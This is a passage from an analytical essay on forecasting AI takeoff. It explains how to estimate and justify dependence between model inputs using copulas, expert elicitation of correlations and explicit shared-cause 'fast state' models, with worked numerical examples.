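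A more plausible explanation is that software improved quickly enough to outweigh slower growth in hardware, in which case more computing power could still have helped throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR that more efficient use of computing power seems to be a large part of the acceleration. The series also measure different things, since the loss figures come from one company and the capacity figures cover AI chips more generally.

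The accelerating trends in pretraining loss and time horizons are not independent evidence of faster progress. A company pretrains a model and then improves it with reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Time horizons depend on both stages, so better pretraining can improve both measures.

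A single event may account for most of the change in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to have proved it. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve comes from clearing a backlog and should count as one observation, however many models lie on it.

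Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index based on a coding test with few attempts and no outside tools. The acceleration came at about the time that developers began using more computing power to run models, relying more on reinforcement learning, and having models reason in text before answering. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects, and the measures agree partly because they reflect the same event.

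Longer data series will help only partly. METR's first suggestion that time horizons had sped up in 2024 relied on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and a later update with more models supported it. But the extra models mostly reduced uncertainty about that one trend. To learn how often two trends speed up together, a forecaster needs many separate episodes of acceleration, and each may take years.

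### Inputs with only one value

Even a very long record would not be enough to estimate tail dependence for an input with a single true value, such as the distance to the limits of software. All models so far fall short of those limits, and a thousand more would not provide a second value.

Data can still create dependence between a forecaster's estimates of such quantities. Suppose she is unsure how much of recent progress came from computing power and how much from software. Her estimates of the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. She then learns their total to within 0.1. If one contribution was larger than she thought, the other must have been smaller, so with normal distributions the correlation between her estimates becomes −0.9.

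She needed only one measurement to get that figure because she knew that the two contributions add up to the total. She could not have found it by counting joint extremes, and a different assumption about how the contributions combine would have given a different answer.

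## How can dependence be justified when there are too few data?

A forecaster who can't estimate dependence from data can ask experts how closely the inputs move together, or she can model the causes that would link them. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner et al., 2018) describes structured questioning of experts as the most sensible option when historical data are missing and independence isn't a reasonable simplification. However, experts' estimates of correlation are rough, and forecasts of extreme outcomes are sensitive to those estimates.

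### From an expert's answers to a Gaussian copula

Risk analysts have traditionally built joint distributions out of conditional probabilities. The expert gives a distribution for A, then one for B at each level of A, then one for C at each combination of A and B. With three levels per input, the eighth input alone needs 2,187 distributions. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, propose a shorter method:

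1. The expert gives a marginal distribution for each input.
2. The expert gives a rank correlation for each pair of inputs, or 28 numbers for eight inputs.
3. The analyst converts each rank correlation to the correlation ρ between two normal variables, using ρ = sin(π × τ/2) for Kendall's tau or ρ = 2 × sin(π × ρ_S/6) for Spearman's rho, written here as ρ_S.
4. The computer draws correlated normal values and converts them to values of the inputs, as in Dorsch's method.

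The second step is the hard one. Clemen and Reilly describe three ways to do it, one of which is for the expert to state the correlation directly, perhaps after looking at scatter plots that show correlations of different strengths.

She can also give a concordance probability. The analyst picks two men at random, tells her that the first weighs less than the second, and asks how likely the first is to be shorter too. If she says two-thirds, Kendall's tau is 2 × 2/3 − 1, or one third, and ρ is 0.5. This works well for a population of people, but Clemen and Reilly warn that it may be less suitable for one-off events. To ask about the size of an endangered frog population and the temperature of its habitat, the analyst has to invent a second, independent population of frogs. Most inputs to AI forecasts have the same problem because each has only one true value.

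The third way is to ask for a conditional percentile. If a man is at the 70th percentile for height, at what percentile would the expert expect his weight to be? Clemen and Reilly use the formula

expected percentile of B = 0.5 + ρ_S × (percentile of A − 0.5)

so an answer of the 60th percentile gives a Spearman's rho of 0.5. This question suits AI inputs better because it asks only how far one piece of news would move one estimate.

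The formula is linear, but the relationship under a Gaussian copula is slightly curved. With that copula, an answer of 60th percentile implies a Spearman's rho of about 0.60 if the expert is giving her mean for B's percentile, and about 0.47 if she is giving her median. An analyst who doesn't specify which he wants can therefore introduce an error of more than 0.1.

### How accurate are the answers?

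Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students all three questions in 1997. The students saw the marginal distributions of the monthly returns on several investments, but no scatter plots, and judged how closely three pairs were related. These are their average answers, converted to correlations.

| Pair | Actual correlation | Stated directly | From concordance | From conditional percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
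| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The students' average answers ranked the pairs correctly with every method, but underestimated the two strong correlations. Individual answers were much worse than the averages. The typical student was off by about 0.25 whichever question they answered, and by more than 0.3 for Chrysler and Eli Lilly. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not a tendency that everyone shares.

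An error of 0.25 in the rank correlation greatly changes the estimated probability of joint extremes. Suppose the true copula is Gaussian with a Spearman's rho of 0.48, so that both inputs are in their top 5% in 1.22% of runs. An expert's estimate of 0.23 would lower that figure to 0.60%, and an estimate of 0.73 would raise it to 2.18%. The overestimate has the same effect as replacing the Gaussian copula with a Gumbel copula at the correct rank correlation.

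Clemen and Reilly are less worried about errors of this size. In their example, a small airline is deciding whether to buy a used plane, and four inputs are uncertain. Including the correlations lowered the standard deviation of the profit from about $23,600 to $20,200, partly because high ticket prices tended to go with fewer hours flown. They then tried every combination of raising each of the four nonzero correlations by 0.25, lowering it by 0.25, or leaving it unchanged. Five of the 81 combinations were mathematically impossible. In half of the other 76, the standard deviation stayed within 13% of its original value.

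That is less reassuring for rare outcomes. Across the 76 cases, the standard deviation of profit was about $15,800 at the 10th percentile and $24,200 at the 90th. If profit followed a normal distribution with a mean of $12,400, the chance of losing more than $20,000 would be 2% with the smaller standard deviation and 9% with the larger.

Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on how to ask experts about dependence in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, and found conflicting results. In one experiment with business students, asking for the probability that two things both happen gave the least accurate answers, which often implied impossible correlations. People tend to overestimate the chance of several things all happening. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy, behind asking for the correlation directly.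 But in a study of 14 air pollution experts, conditional probabilities were more accurate on average, although the three most accurate experts had stated correlations directly.

Many of these studies used students and familiar pairs such as height and weight. Werner and colleagues report that training and frequent feedback improve people's estimates of correlation, but AI forecasters get almost no feedback on their estimates. A good record of estimating single quantities may not help either, since the experts who did that best in one study were not the best at judging dependence. People also see links between things because examples come easily to mind, a bias called illusory correlation. A forecaster who has read several scenarios in which every trend accelerates at once could easily make this mistake.

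### A question that separates the copula families

An analyst cannot choose a copula from a rank correlation alone. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which analysts had asked experts about dependence, and complain that analysts often fail to justify the copula family they chose. They suggest asking the expert how likely one input is to exceed a high percentile if the other does, repeating the question for several percentiles, and comparing the answers with the probabilities that different copulas imply.

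Two or three such questions are enough to illustrate this, and they should use percentiles of speed, as described earlier. If input A is in the faster half of its range, how likely is B to be in the faster half of its own? If A is in its fastest 5%, how likely is B to be in its fastest 5%? If A is in its slowest 5%, how likely is B to be in its slowest 5%? All the copulas below have a Kendall's tau of one third.

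| Copula, applied to speeds | Both in faster half, given one | Both in fastest 5%, given one | Both in slowest 5%, given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 67% | 10% | 51% |
| Gaussian | 67% | 24% | 24% |
| t, ν = 4 | 67% | 34% | 34% |
| Gumbel | 67% | 44% | 17% |
| Survival Clayton | 67% | 51% | 10% |

The forecaster's first answer sets the strength of the dependence, and the second narrows down the copula family. If the first answer is 67%, a second answer of 24% fits the Gaussian copula, 44% fits the Gumbel, and 51% fits the survival Clayton.

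The first question is necessary because 44% alone also fits a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.75. With that copula, the answer to the first question would be 77% instead of 67%.

Few people could tell 44% from 51%, but a forecaster may be able to say whether her answer to the second question is nearer to a tenth, a quarter or a half. That is enough to rule out some copulas but not to pick one with confidence. The third question helps a little, because a forecaster who thinks very slow values are almost unrelated should prefer the survival Clayton to the Gumbel.

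Specialists in human error have long used a fixed scale for judgements like these. Werner and colleagues describe a technique from 1983 that turns words into conditional probabilities with the formula

P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If B has a 5% chance of happening, these give about 10%, 19% and 53%. The scale was meant for mistakes by people carrying out related tasks, so it is no evidence about AI inputs, but it does give a forecaster some reference points for what "high" might mean.

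### Modelling the shared cause

Clemen and Reilly think that conditional probabilities may suit an expert better than correlations when she understands what causes what. For example, an engineer judging whether a reactor's containment vessel will fail would naturally start by considering which other systems have already failed.

Werner and colleagues describe how Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro turned this idea into a way of asking insurance experts about extremes. The expert lists the events that could make loss X extremely large. For each event, she estimates how likely it is to have happened if X is extremely large, and how likely Y is to be extremely large if the event has happened. Multiplying the two numbers for each event and adding up the products gives the approximate chance that Y is extremely large when X is. The actuaries who tried this method found it easy.

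A forecaster can also put the event into the simulation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is in a fast state, in which each of two inputs has a 40% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. Within each state the inputs are independent. The fast state then accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points above each input's 95th percentile. The remaining 1 point has to come from the ordinary state, so each input's chance there is 1%/90%, or about 1.1%. The chance that both inputs exceed their 95th percentiles is

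0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.011² = 1.6%

compared with 0.25% under independence. Arbenz and Canestraro's questions lead to the same figure. If A is in its top 5%, the chance that the world is in the fast state is 4%/5%, or 80%, and B then has a 40% chance of being in its top 5%. The product is 32%, and 32% of 5% is 1.6%.

That is more joint extremes than a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives, but Spearman's rank correlation is only 0.04 if the values below the 95th percentile are spread evenly in both states. An expert who believed in this fast state and correctly answered a question about rank correlation would say that the inputs are almost unrelated, and the analyst would then build a copula with hardly any joint extremes.

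The fast state is also easy to extend to more inputs. With three such inputs, all three are in their top 5% in 0.64% of runs, compared with 0.50% for a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. But a single fast state has less effect on the link between more extreme values. If values above the 95th percentile are also spread evenly, two inputs are both in their top 1% in 0.064% of runs, about half the Gaussian figure. To keep the link strong there, the forecaster would need an even faster and rarer state, or a shared factor that varies continuously.

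Disagreement between forecasters works in the same way. Suppose two forecasters both treat A and B as independent, but one gives each input a 9% chance of passing a threshold and the other gives each a 1% chance. Averaging their joint distributions gives each input a 5% chance and both together a 0.41% chance, rather than the 0.25% that independence would imply. Werner and colleagues note that averaging doesn't generally preserve independence, which some theorists regard as a flaw. Here the resulting dependence seems right, because learning that A had passed the threshold would be a reason to trust the first forecaster about B.

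Choosing the 10% and the 40% still requires judgement. When AI data are scarce, Perrier borrows distributions from comparable processes and adds a small chance of an extreme state. That mixture models the failure of a single component, but the approach could also help with shared causes. A forecaster might estimate the chance of a fast state from how often other fields have adopted a much better method, although she would have to decide which fields count.

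### Causes that push AI inputs the same way

A new paradigm for building AI is the clearest candidate for a fast state. It could come with its own easy improvements, which would increase the returns to software research, and it could also raise the limits on software progress. Davidson and Houlden's model leaves out both this possibility and the possibility that the current paradigm stops producing progress soon after full automation. They say their results therefore understate the chances of both very fast and very slow progress.

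How well AI automates research could also affect several inputs. In Davidson and Houlden's economic model, raising α, the importance of research labour, from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the initial speed-up from 15 to 26 and the returns from 1.2 to 1.44 if nothing else changes. Lowering α to 0.4 reduces them to 9 and 0.96. So if research depends less on large experiments than expected, both inputs shift towards faster progress.

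Davidson and Houlden's direct evidence about the returns weakens this link but probably doesn't remove it. They lowered their estimate from 4 to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing in their scenario, and that reduction should be smaller the less experiments matter.

### Causes that push them apart

The same paper contains an argument for a negative link. If full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast, earlier AI systems may already have made it 10 times as fast and used up the easiest improvements. Software would then be closer to its limits when full automation arrives, and the returns would be lower. Starting from the model's median values, three extra orders of magnitude of earlier progress would cut the returns from 1.2 to about 0.87 and the distance to the limits from 11 orders of magnitude to 8. Progress would then slow from the start instead of accelerating.

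The gradual version of the model already includes this effect. AI's contribution builds up over five years, so a run with a larger final speed-up makes more progress along the way and has lower returns by the time it reaches that speed-up. Adding a negative correlation to this version for the same reason would count the effect twice.

Daniel Kokotajlo has a related reason for doubting that early automation goes with a fast takeoff. If automation comes late, companies will already have accumulated a vast amount of computing power. The first methods to succeed may also use it inefficiently, which would leave room for quick improvement. In the AI Futures Model, however, delaying automation made takeoff longer, probably because computing power was growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo's argument concerns the amount of computing power, not its growth rate, so both effects could be real. Whether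 early automation goes with a faster or slower takeoff overall depends on which effect is stronger.

Limited resources can also make inputs negatively correlated. A company that uses more of its computing power for training has less left for experiments, unless its total supply grows.

Opposing causes of dependence may roughly cancel in the middle of the distribution but not where both inputs are very high. Suppose the two-state example also includes a constraint that gives the inputs a Gaussian copula with a correlation of −0.3 within each state. Spearman's rho across all runs is then about −0.2, but both inputs are in their top 5% in about 1.15% of runs, more than four times the 0.25% expected under independence. A forecaster could therefore be right that high speed-ups usually go with low returns, but wrong to conclude that very high values of both are less likely than under independence.

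### What belief each copula expresses

A forecaster who doesn't want to model a cause explicitly can choose a copula that produces roughly the same dependence as the cause would. The descriptions below again apply to percentiles of speed.

A t copula is suitable when a forecaster's estimates may share an error of unknown direction. For example, if all her estimates rest on one set of misleading benchmarks, they could all be far off, but she can't say whether they are too fast or too slow. The t copula also leaves a noticeable chance that the two errors go in opposite directions. With a correlation of 0.5 and a ν of 4, if A is in its fastest 5%, B has a 2.6% chance of being in its slowest 5%, compared with 0.1% under a Gaussian copula. A forecaster who thinks 2.6% is far too high shouldn't use this t copula.

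To model something that would speed up several inputs at once, such as a new paradigm, a forecaster could use a Gumbel or survival Clayton copula. The survival Clayton fits better if she thinks slow progress in each input would mostly have its own cause, while the Gumbel keeps the inputs moderately dependent when progress is slow.

A Clayton copula on growth rates fits trends that share a bottleneck. A long interruption to chip production could slow several trends at once, but removing that bottleneck wouldn't make any of them exceptionally fast, because that would still require favorable developments specific to each trend. As shown earlier, this copula makes joint fast progress less likely than the Gaussian does.

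The Gaussian copula is still reasonable if she can think only of many small influences. None of these copulas can represent both a rare accelerant and an everyday constraint that works in the opposite direction, as in the last example.

### Does an explicit cause just add more guesses?

Each cause added to a model needs new numbers, and the forecaster has no data for those either. If, in the two-state example, she had put the chance of exceeding the 95th percentile in the fast state at 20% or 50% instead of 40%, the joint probability would be 0.5% or 2.5% instead of 1.6%. That range is as wide as the one produced by an error of 0.25 in an expert's rank correlation, so modelling the cause explicitly doesn't make the final number more certain.

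Choosing a copula also involves guessing about causes. The sampling method for a survival Clayton copula with θ = 1 draws one shared number, V, in each run. V is below 0.05 in about 5% of runs, and in those runs each input has at least a 39% chance of being in its fastest 5%. A modeller who picks this copula has therefore assumed something very like a fast state, with its probability and strength set by a convenient formula. If she instead names a cause, such as a new paradigm, other people can at least argue that it is more or less likely than she thinks.

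There is also some evidence that people judge causes better one at a time. In an experiment that Werner and colleagues describe, participants used a small simulation to learn how three causes could make an imaginary rock defy gravity. Their estimates were most accurate when they judged each cause separately, with an allowance for causes outside the model, and least accurate when they gave conditional probabilities directly. However, the participants could watch the causes at work, which AI forecasters can't do for a paradigm that doesn't exist yet.

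A model with an explicit cause is also easier to update. If a company adopts a new method that clearly puts the world in the fast state, the forecaster can set that state's probability to 100%. Each input's chance of exceeding its old 95th percentile then rises from 5% to 40%, and the chance that both do rises from 1.6% to 16%. With only a copula, she would have to work out new marginals and a new dependence assumption separately.

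The main danger is leaving out a shared cause. Independence within each state is an assumption, and it fails if another cause, such as an error in the historical data, affects both inputs regardless of the state.
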